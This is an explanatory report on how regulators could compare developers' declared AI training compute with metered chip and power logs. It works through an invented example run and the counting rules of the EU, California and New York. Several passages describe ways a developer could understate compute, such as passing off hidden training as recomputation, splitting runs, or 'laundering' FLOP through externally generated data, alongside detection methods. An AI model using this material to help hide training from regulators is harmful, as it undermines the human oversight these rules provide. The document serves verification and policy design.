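# Setting tolerable margins between metered and declared AI training compute

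## Declared compute, metered compute and why a margin is needed

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the text that followed, and adjust the parameters slightly. They repeat this with new batches, often for weeks or months. Each step takes a fairly predictable amount of arithmetic, so the total is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*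 (2025).

These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations per second (an illustrative speed) would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips would need about 29 days. FLOP is a count of operations, like kilometres on an odometer, while FLOP/s is the unit for a chip's speed.

Lawmakers chose training compute because they wanted to identify the most capable models early, and nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for the choice. Compute correlates with capability. Developers can estimate it before they start training. It tracks cost, so rules based on it fall on the best-funded companies. Outsiders, such as the cloud companies that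 rent out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing anything proprietary. This last property makes a second, independent figure conceivable, because computation on this scale occupies chips and uses electricity, and both leave records.

The link between compute and capability is loosening, as Erben and colleagues also point out. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, some models now gain much of their ability from extra computation while answering, and developers train on data that other models generated. The study therefore recommends using thresholds to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, and advises against treating a fixed number as a fixed level of capability. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable approach for now. If 10^25 FLOP is only a rough marker of risk, a measurement error of a few per cent matters little for judging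 how dangerous a model is. But the statute sets an exact threshold, so the same error can determine whether the developer has legal duties.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets the lower of the two main thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This classes the model as one "with systemic risk", and its provider (roughly, the developer that puts it on the market) must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

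That figure dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Act lets the Commission amend the figure without a new statute, by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. But the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026 and marks that year's amendments, still gives the figure as 10^25, and no later change has come to light. No revised version of the July 2025 guidelines has come to light either, although the Commission promised to review them as the technology develops. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases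 its enforcement on them.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot lower its count by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. The law covers a company once it has begun training and intends to use that much compute, but the heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million.

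New York adopted the same number and almost the same words in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, only the other two thresholds bind developers.

An older source for the 10^26 figure is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that many operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

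### Who works out the number

Under all of these rules, the developer calculates its own compute. In the EU, a provider whose model stays under the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, but it must still keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, on request. This documentation duty applies well below that threshold, because the Commission generally treats a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP. Some open-source models are exempt, so they may have no documented compute figure to check.

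The two American statutes are further from requiring a declaration that can be checked. California's transparency report must include such things as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments, but not training compute. New York adds a disclosure statement, which under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) must identify the developer, its offices, its main owners and its contact persons, but need not give a compute figure. A company that judges its training compute to be below 10^26 operations can file nothing. New York's new oversight office may add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could perhaps require the compute figure without new legislation. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think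 tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

No known law requires anyone to compare a developer's figure with chip logs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, and compute use is one of their two examples. On 18 November 2026, California's Governor Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight of developers, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). An outside overseer might well look at compute, but the proposal is not yet law.

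### Two figures for one training run

Declared compute is the training compute that a developer reports for a model. Metered compute would give an authority a second figure, inferred from chip logs, hardware counters or power meters.

The example used throughout is an invented training run. Its developer declares 7.0×10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU threshold of 1.0×10^25. The raw chip log totals 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The logged figure is 1.71 times the declared one, so the chips seem to have done 71% more work than the developer reported.

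On its face that looks like a developer hiding a model from the regulator. It may be nothing of the kind. A chip log covers whatever the chips did, including calculations repeated to save memory and jobs that the law does not ask anyone to count. A fair comparison has to take those out first. What remains is the reconciled count, and the quantity to judge is

discrepancy ratio = reconciled count ÷ declared compute.

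A ratio is better than a difference for comparing metered and declared compute because measurement errors tend to grow with the size of the run. A meter that reads 10% high overshoots by 10^23 FLOP on a run of 10^24 FLOP and by 10^24 FLOP on a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the percentage error is the same.

Even after a perfect reconciliation, the ratio would seldom be exactly 1, because the meter and the developer's own estimate both have some error. If those errors were as likely to push the ratio up as down, a rule that flagged every ratio above 1 would flag half of all honest developers. An authority therefore needs a margin, the discrepancy ratio above which it examines a declaration further.

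Any margin will produce both false alarms and missed under-reporting. With a margin of 1.25, chosen here only for illustration, a false alarm occurs if the invented declaration of 7.0×10^24 FLOP is accurate but the reconciled count comes out at 9.1×10^24 because the meter reads high. The ratio is then 1.30, and the authority flags an honest developer. The authority misses under-reporting if another developer uses 1.1×10^25 FLOP but declares 9.0×10^24. With an accurate meter, the ratio is 1.22 and the declaration passes, although the model is over the threshold and its provider owes the full set of duties.

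Widening the margin means fewer honest developers are flagged, but more under-declared runs pass. An authority that wanted to avoid disputes over raw logs might set the margin at 1.75, high enough for the example run to pass without reconciliation. A developer could then train a model with 1.7×10^25 FLOP, declare just under 1.0×10^25, and pass. A narrow margin takes up staff time, requires developers to disclose sensitive records, and probably loses some goodwill among those who did nothing wrong.

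### What a flag means

Exceeding the margin should lead only to an examination, because the ratio of metered to declared compute shows how far the two figures disagree but not which is wrong. A ratio of 1.5 could come from a faulty meter, a reconciliation that left in work the law excludes, a careless estimate or a deliberate understatement. To tell these apart, someone has to look at job records and ask the developer what the extra computation was for.

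There is also a legal reason for a margin. Under the EU Act, a provider's duty to notify depends on whether the computation that the law counts passed 10^25 FLOP, not on the ratio of metered to declared compute. A developer that declares 2.0×10^24 FLOP but used 3.0×10^24 has made a bad estimate, with a ratio of 1.5, but its model is still far below the systemic-risk threshold. Even crossing that threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission's guidelines include a procedure for contesting the classification. California's law bans false or misleading statements but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption applies to statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks and would not cover a compute figure, but a similar one would make sense for compute.

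The EU already has powers for the later stages of such a process. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. The open letter that Uuk summarises describes an escalation ladder that starts with requests for information, and a discrepancy above the margin would be a reasonable ground for one.

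The test should also be stricter when metered compute is above the declared figure than when it is below. Duties begin above a threshold, so a developer that wants to avoid them has a reason to declare too little and hardly any reason to declare too much. An understated run would produce a log well above the declaration. A log below the declaration usually has a more ordinary explanation, such as a cautious developer rounding up or some of the training taking place on unlogged chips.

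The second of those explanations needs checking, however, because incomplete metering can hide under-declared compute. Suppose the developer in the example had really used 1.1×10^25 FLOP, and the meters covered only 60% of its chips. If the work was spread evenly, the log would show 6.6×10^24 FLOP, and the ratio to the declared 7.0×10^24 would be 0.94, which would look fine. Such a ratio is reassuring only if the authority knows that the meters covered the whole run. When the log falls far short of the declaration, the authority should check the meters' coverage before suspecting the declared figure.

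In this case, the log exceeds the declaration by 5.0×10^24 FLOP. For the declaration to be exactly right, all of that excess, about 42% of the logged total, would have to be measurement error or work that the developer need not declare. Even if the declaration is wrong, the model is still below the EU threshold if a little over 2.0×10^24 FLOP, or one-sixth of the log, can be subtracted. The model's legal class under the EU Act therefore depends on what an examiner may properly subtract. The subtraction doesn't affect the model's status in California or New York, because even the full log is only 12% of their 10^26 FLOP threshold.

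## Differences that come from counting rules

The developer's declaration requirements determine what an examiner may subtract from a chip log. Part of the gap between metered and declared compute comes from how the counting rules define compute, so better meters would not shrink it. One fixed margin cannot allow for this part either, because it can be a third of the declared figure for one run and close to nothing for another.

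### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

Model FLOP are the operations that the training algorithm mathematically requires, while hardware FLOP are those the chips execute. The NVIDIA paper *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) points out that model FLOP depend only on the model. Two teams that train the same model on the same data therefore have the same model FLOP, but their hardware FLOP may differ considerably.

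The usual reason is recomputation. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the chips make a forward pass, in which they calculate the model's prediction layer by layer, and then a backward pass, in which they work out how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about 4, because the chips must work out how the error depends on each layer's inputs and also how it depends on each layer's parameters. Together that gives

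model FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and in a large model these can take up more memory than the chips have. Developers can save memory by keeping only the results at the boundaries between layers and calculating the rest again when the backward pass needs them. If they do this for the whole model, the chips in effect make a second forward pass, which costs another 2 operations per parameter per token:

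hardware FLOP ÷ model FLOP = (2 + 4 + 2) ÷ (2 + 4) = 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33.

"Parameters" in the formula means only those that a token passes through. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model from the American developer Reflection AI that has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token. Using the larger number would overstate Beam's compute by a factor of about 21.

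The factor of 1.33 applies only to full recomputation. Korthikanti and colleagues developed a selective method that recalculates only the parts of each layer that need a lot of memory but little arithmetic. They calculated that it would add 2.7% to the operations for GPT-3 and 1.6% for a model three times as large. They also timed a single layer and found that full recomputation made it take 39% longer, rather than the 33% they expected. A separate optimisation had already shortened the backward pass, so the extra forward pass was a larger share of the total time. An examiner who inferred the extra operations from the extra running time would therefore slightly overestimate them.

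The factor can also change between stages of one model's training. Reflection needed no recomputation for Beam's pretraining, the long first stage on general text, but used full recomputation for reinforcement learning on long texts. An examiner therefore needs to know the recomputation setting for each stage and weight the resulting factor by that stage's share of the model FLOP. If full recomputation applied to a quarter of the model FLOP, the overall factor would be 1 + 0.25 × 0.33, or about 1.08.

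Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of an operator that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips executed 1.5×10^25 because of recomputation. Full recomputation, which adds one forward pass, would bring the total only to 1.33×10^25, so it can't explain the whole difference. They worry that if an inspector accepts "recomputation" as the explanation for 5×10^24 FLOP without checking, the operator could use the gap to hide an undeclared training run of that size. They also observe that hardware FLOP are easier to measure from outside, because calculating model FLOP requires knowing how many tokens the chips processed. Converting the metered hardware FLOP into the model FLOP that the law requires therefore depends on information that the developer holds.

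### What the different rules count

Counting rules differ on several items, including recomputation, discarded branches, synthetic data and teacher models. A discarded branch is a version of the model that the developer trained and then dropped. Synthetic data is training material that a model generated. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger.

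The European Commission's guidance sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and lists examples that they need not include. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published an older set of rules in its *Issue Brief* of May 2024. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, criticise the Forum's rules and propose counting all the compute that a developer uses on a project. They would exempt open resources that the developer got free from others, and work done only to reduce risks to society.

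| Item | European Commission, 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, 2024 | Casper and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
| Discarded branches | Not named; excluded if they only taught the staff something | Excluded | Counted |
| Evaluations | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Not addressed | Counted, except tests done only to reduce risks to society |
| Failed runs | Not named; failed experiments with synthetic data excluded | Not named; similar to discarded versions | Not named; counted under the general rule |
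| Synthetic data | Counted unless publicly accessible, including samples generated and thrown away | Not addressed | Counted, except open data obtained free from others |
| Teacher models | Training of the teacher excluded | Not addressed | Counted |
| Numerical precision | All operations count equally | All operations count equally | Not addressed |

Failed runs matter even though the rules do not mention them. Large training jobs crash often, and after each crash the developer returns to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the lost steps. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days and needed 103 recoveries. Only 77% of that time went into steps that survived into the final model. The other 23% is an upper limit on repeated computation, because the chips spent part of it waiting for restarts. The cluster also spent 1.7 days on other work, which a chip log would include. On a natural reading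 of the Commission's general rule, steps that the developer rolled back need not count because they did not contribute to the model, but the guidelines do not settle the point.

The guidelines also define training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is a cumulative total that also includes compute used for tasks such as generating synthetic data. A provider could correctly write 7.5×10^24 FLOP in its technical documentation and use 9.0×10^24 for the threshold test. The reconciled count should match the second figure. An authority that compared it with the first would find a 20% discrepancy even though both figures are correct.

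Providers "need not" include recomputation, but they may. One of the Commission's two suggested methods multiplies the number of chips by the time, their peak speed and their utilisation. If the utilisation figure reflects everything the chips executed, the declaration already includes recomputation. Dividing the logged compute by 1.33 would then remove recomputation from the log but not from the declaration, and an understated declaration could pass. The examiner has to find out how the developer calculated its number before correcting anything. The Commission's 30% tolerance does not help, because it covers errors in estimating the compute and does not specify which compute to estimate.

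Precision is simpler, as long as both sides use the same convention. Chips can compute with 16-bit numbers, or faster but less exactly with 8-bit numbers, and both the Commission and the Forum count each operation once at either precision. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), instead measures chip capacity by multiplying operations by bit length, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. If an authority kept its logs in 16-bit equivalents, a run done entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would appear to be half its declared size.

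California and New York have no comparable list of exclusions. Their definitions refer to the operations used in training, which, read literally, could include the repeated ones. A developer with a total near 10^26 operations might therefore have to report a different figure under California law than under EU rules.

### Whether exclusions invite gaming

The Forum reasons that compute is a proxy for capability, so operations that add no capability should not count. In its view, recomputation only saves memory, and a discarded branch leaves no information in the final model. Casper and colleagues reply that narrow rules create loopholes, because developers will find ways to shift work into exempt categories. They also argue that discarded work can improve the final model, because developers often train several versions with different settings and keep the best.

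The Commission accepts that argument for synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. The same reasoning seems to apply to ten trained versions of a model, at least when the developer keeps only the highest scorer. However, the guidelines exclude compute that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", and a developer could try to claim that exclusion for its nine rejected versions.

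Excluding a teacher model's training seems to me the exclusion that is hardest to justify in a measure of capability, because what the student can do comes largely from the teacher. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives an old example in a 2025 essay written with staff of Google DeepMind: the language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which V3 learned. The Commission would also leave out the teacher's training, although it does count the forward passes that generate private training data. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, instead proposes counting a computation if changing its result could change the model's output,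 which would clearly include a teacher's training.

The Forum has the better case on recomputation. A developer with more memory would have got the same model without the extra operations, and an examiner can check the claim against the training configuration. Counting recomputation would also penalise developers with older chips that have less memory.

Casper and colleagues' broad count would make declarations easier to compare with the metered log, because they would include nearly everything and less would have to be subtracted. The main difficulty would then be deciding which model each piece of work belongs to, since a company's basic research may serve several. Casper and colleagues concede that some ambiguity is inevitable, and would handle it by requiring itemised reports that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption.

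Itemised reports would be just as useful under the Commission's rules, because a developer could hide training in any deduction. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of tamper-resistant hardware for checking how people use AI chips, describes a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre is serving users when the whole facility is working on one training run. A developer could also pass off successive parts of a large run as separate small ones. An examiner should therefore subtract only work that job records identify, not a percentage that the developer calls typical.

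### Counted work that the log leaves out

Some counting rules can instead make declared compute larger than metered compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as the model's pretraining, which it calls a relatively extreme case. The data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a log of the cluster that trained phi-4 would presumably not have included the compute used to generate it. Under the Commission's rules, a developer has to count that compute if the data is not publicly accessible.

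Suppose a developer uses 7.2×10^24 FLOP on its training cluster and another 1.8×10^24 elsewhere to generate private data. It correctly declares 9.0×10^24. Even a perfect meter on the training cluster would record only 0.80 of the declared total. A model that starts from existing weights produces a similar result, because the Commission wants the compute used to produce those weights included, and that compute may have been used on another cluster a year earlier.

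The same arrangement can conceal an understatement. Another developer uses 9.9×10^24 FLOP for training and about 2.5×10^24 to generate private data elsewhere, for a true total of 1.24×10^25. It declares only the 9.9×10^24 used for training. The ratio is exactly 1.00, yet the model is well over the EU threshold of 10^25. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this practice FLOP "laundering" and suggests that the log also record the amount and a digital fingerprint of data entering the cluster from outside. An examiner could then ask where the data came from. The compute behind purchased data might still be uncertain, because a customer who queries another company's model seldom knows how many operations each answer took.

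Reinforcement learning makes this a bigger problem. The model generates attempts at many tasks, the attempts are scored, and the training chips then update the parameters. For Beam, Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to generate attempts for every chip that did the training. The Commission's guidelines do not explicitly mention such attempts, but the general rule seems to cover them because they contribute to the model's capabilities. A log of the training chips alone would leave out around four-fifths of the chips involved, though probably a smaller share of the arithmetic, since memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text.

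### A cap on hardware FLOP per model FLOP

An authority could also limit the gap instead of reconstructing it afterwards. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss how an inspector could check that a data centre did nothing large beyond its declared work. In one of their options the inspector estimates hardware FLOP from measurements such as power draw and then calculates

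operations accounted for = declared model FLOP × permitted ratio of hardware to model FLOP.

Anything above that is unexplained. They want the inspector to assume a low ratio (1 is the strictest possible) so that nobody can present a hidden run as recomputation.

For the invented run, a permitted ratio of 1.33 would account for 9.3×10^24 of the 1.2×10^25 FLOP in the log and leave 2.7×10^24 unexplained. A ratio of 1 would leave 5.0×10^24 unexplained, although 2.3×10^24 of that is legitimate work if the declaration is accurate and the developer used full recomputation. But a cap of 1.33 would also let a developer that declared 7.0×10^24 and recomputed nothing do another 2.3×10^24 of undeclared training.

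Baker and colleagues acknowledge that honest developers might be unable to account for all their use. They propose setting the ratio in advance as a rule that developers must follow. A ratio of 1 would effectively ban recomputation, which they say would carry "substantial efficiency costs for training". Developers would have to find the memory that recomputation saves another way, such as by spreading the model over more chips. A ratio of 1 would not reduce efficiency during inference, when a finished model answers queries, because there is no backward pass and normally nothing to recompute.

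A cap slightly above 1 might be much less of a burden. Korthikanti and colleagues combined selective recomputation with a better way of dividing activations among chips, and training ran 29–32% faster than with full recomputation. Their utilisation figures imply ratios of only 1.01 to 1.05. But they tested on passages of 2,048 tokens, and the extra work from selective recomputation grows with passage length. Reflection still chose full recomputation for long texts in 2026. A single cap of 1.05 would suit a run like Beam's pretraining but rule out the way Reflection did its reinforcement learning, so an authority that wanted a cap would probably need a different one for each stage of training.

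### Reconciling the example run

For illustration, we assume that the invented run's declared 7.0×10^24 FLOP leaves out recomputation, and that job records confirm full recomputation throughout. We also assume that evaluations and restarts make up 4% of what remains after correcting for recomputation, and that the log covers all the work the developer had to declare.

| Step | FLOP | Ratio to declared compute |
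|---|---|---|
| Raw chip log | 1.20×10^25 | 1.71 |
| Divided by 1.33 for recomputation | 9.0×10^24 | 1.29 |
| Less 4% for evaluations and restarts | 8.64×10^24 | 1.23 |

The reconciled count is 8.64×10^24 FLOP, and the discrepancy ratio is 1.23. Recomputation accounts for 3.0×10^24 of the original excess of 5.0×10^24 FLOP, and evaluations and restarts account for 0.36×10^24. The model now appears to be under the EU threshold.

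Whether the model is over the threshold depends mainly on the recomputation claim. If the developer had used the selective method, which adds 2.7% more operations, the reconciled count would be 1.12×10^25, over the threshold, and the ratio would be 1.60. With the other assumptions unchanged, the count stays at or below 10^25 only if the chips executed at least 1.15 times the model FLOP. That would require full recomputation for about 46% of the training, measured in model FLOP, so recomputing only in a short final stage would not be enough. The examiner should therefore first ask for the training configuration of each stage, and could also repeat a short stretch of the run with hardware counters switched on, a technique that Baker and colleagues suggest for counting operations.

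The remaining 1.64×10^24 FLOP may still include exempt work, such as a discarded branch, if the developer can produce records of it. The rest is error or understatement.

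## How accurately chips and power meters measure training compute

The invented run's reconciled count exceeds its declaration by 1.64×10^24 FLOP, and error in the chip log could account for some or all of the excess. The size of that error depends on the kind of meter. Meters rarely count individual operations. They usually record something related, such as hours of use, busy cycles or electricity, which is then converted into FLOP.

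The methods differ widely in readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. The table starts from those April ratings and adds later evidence.

| Method | What it records | What else the FLOP total needs | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | How many chips a job used and for how long | Peak speed and utilisation | Currently deployable |
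| Performance counters | How busy each chip's arithmetic units were, and its clock speed | Operations per cycle, which depend on the number format | In use for monitoring efficiency; tamper-resistant versions require R&D |
| Guarantee processors | FLOP logs that chips pass on with their data | A count on each chip, from another method | Requires R&D |
| Power meters | Electricity use | Energy per operation for that chip and workload | Currently deployable for coarse detection of AI work; experimental for FLOP totals |

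### Chip-hours and utilisation

The simplest method is one that the Commission also suggests to developers, and it needs no new equipment:

FLOP = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

To bill their customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But each company sees only its own customers' use, and these records do not cover developers that own their chips.

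Suppose the invented run used 16,384 NVIDIA H100s, each with a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips ran for 21.4 days at 40% utilisation, they performed 1.2×10^25 FLOP, the total in the log. At 35% utilisation, the total would be 1.05×10^25 FLOP. The number of chips, the running time and the peak speed are all fairly easy to establish, so nearly all the error comes from utilisation.

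Utilisation varies widely. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training utilisation across a group of NVIDIA's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35–50% that NVIDIA considers healthy. An authority that assumed 40% would have estimated about twice the true figure. Even applying the correct average to every job would produce errors of around a third, because utilisation across 608 training jobs that the same researchers measured averaged 25.0% with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points.

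Even a developer's own utilisation figure may not apply to the whole training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a utilisation of 21% for pretraining when the job was running steadily, but 18% once it includes the slow periods after restarts. Using 21% for the whole run would overstate the compute by 17%. Both figures exclude recomputation, so compute calculated from them is model FLOP. If the developer supplies the utilisation figure, the authority's check is also not fully independent of the declaration.

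### Performance counters on the chip

Counters can replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one. NVIDIA's data-centre chips do most of their training arithmetic in tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. A built-in counter records the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are busy. Pedersen and colleagues adjust this for the speed at which the clock was running:

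utilisation = share of busy cycles × clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed.

If the tensor cores are busy half the time and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is 40%. Multiplying utilisation by the chip's peak speed and the running time gives the total FLOP. The counter doesn't include arithmetic outside the tensor cores, but this hardly matters because matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical language model layer.

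Pedersen and colleagues first tested this on 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size, using the H100 and the newer GB200. The estimates tended to be one or two percentage points too high. Chips process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros, so they execute more operations than the problem requires. For large matrices that fit the blocks well, this padding added 2–3% on average and at most about 9%. After the researchers corrected for it, at least 95% of the estimates in every test were within two points of the true utilisation. On the H100, the average error was below 0.6 points. Because these are percentage points of utilisation, an error of two points at 25% utilisation is an error of 8% in the compute.

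In a harder test, on the 608 training jobs, the researchers compared the counters with the utilisation that the training software had calculated from each model's design. The two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, about a quarter of the typical utilisation. Part of the difference came from the software, which used the wrong formula for 82 of the jobs and in one case inflated the operation count about threefold.

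The two measures agreed more closely on large jobs. In the groups with 768 or more chips, the average gap was between 0.3 and 4.1 points. Dividing each gap by that group's average utilisation gives a disagreement of 2–12% of the compute. These are probably the most useful published figures for an authority, although the largest of these jobs used only 5,888 chips, and a disagreement between two measures is not enough to tell which is wrong. Pedersen and colleagues trace the biggest disagreements to the software. That seems mostly right, but in the threefold case, correcting the formula lowered the software's figure from 54% to 18%, which was still 8 points below the 26% measured by the counters.

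In another job, which trained a model to generate images and video, the software reported 26% and the counters 34%. The software had left out full recomputation, and including it raised the software's figure to 33%.

An authority also needs to know the number format to convert utilisation into FLOP. An H100's tensor cores do twice as many operations per cycle in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but the counter records only that they are busy. NVIDIA's profiling tools can count the operations in each format, but they slow the job down and suit short tests better than months of logging.

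NVIDIA now uses the counters across large groups of its own chips. During about 30 days of training on 6,144 GB200s, the counters agreed with the software to within one point on average. The method therefore already works when the operator cooperates. Ansari still rates on-chip metering as requiring R&D, because existing counters were designed for debugging and an operator can reach them through the chip's firmware. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) wrote in November that tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters do not yet exist.

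### Guarantee processors and FLOP receipts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor to address the tampering problem. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with this second, openly designed processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which would inspect them and sign statements about them.

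*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains how the processors could add up the compute that went into one model. Each processor keeps a list of the chips that have contributed to its data and the FLOP each chip has performed. It attaches this list to any data it sends to another chip. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list, and if a chip is on both lists, it keeps the higher FLOP figure.

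Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each message carried only a running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, it gets the correct total of 3,000. Even a list for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

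Receipts establish which chips contributed to a model, but they do not make the count of each chip's compute more accurate. That count would still come from performance counters, code analysis or power use, and would have the same errors. Receipts might also leave out work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts to generate training data, although the European Commission wants rejected samples counted.

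Petrie and colleagues suggest that the system could certify that a model used "less than *X* total FLOP" without disclosing the exact number. Such a certificate would show that a model was below a legal threshold, but an authority could not calculate a discrepancy ratio from it. A regime that relies on margins would therefore need the processors to release the total, at least to an examiner.

Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any verification method. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such features and another 4 years to deploy them widely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier training. In the meantime, Ansari suggests using the existing counters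 for domestic regulation, where the companies running the chips cooperate.

### From electricity to operations

Chips use more electricity when they do more work, so an authority could in principle calculate

FLOP = (energy used − energy for idling and other overhead) ÷ energy per operation.

The result is hardware FLOP, because repeated operations use energy too.

Reading energy use is the easiest part of measuring training compute. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested the built-in power sensors of more than 70 NVIDIA chips and compared about 20 of them with an external meter. Most of those 20 or so read within 5% of the meter. The error was proportional to the power and differed even between chips of the same model.

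They also found that the sensor on the A100, the H100's predecessor, measures for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, as does the H100's sensor in one of its modes. In a short test with a rapidly changing load, this gave the energy readings a standard deviation of up to 30%. Most of that error should disappear over weeks of training, because the sensor takes many more samples. Kimpson and colleagues point out that NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter.

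Power readings also depend on where the meter is. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) compares two sets of sensors on supercomputers with AMD chips. The server-level sensors always read higher than those on the chips because they measure the electricity before its final voltage conversion. The difference can be much greater for a whole system, which also includes processors, memory and fans. In *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025), estimates of a system's total energy based only on the AI chips' readings were wrong by 28–44% on average. That test covered inference, but a training cluster also has equipment that the chips' sensors do not measure. An authority would therefore have to calibrate for the exact point at which it measures.

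Energy per operation is the hardest part because, even on the same chip, it changes with the number format, the data and the voltage, and chips also spend energy moving data. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that jobs on A100s with nearly the same running time differed by a factor of up to 6.6 in energy per chip. But given the workload, its model predicted the energy of training jobs to within 4.4% on average for single chips and 3.0% for groups of up to eight.

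This suggests that a power meter is better used to check a declared training run than to infer an unknown workload from its energy use. The authority could ask for the training configuration, calculate how much energy the declared run should have needed, and compare that with the meter reading.

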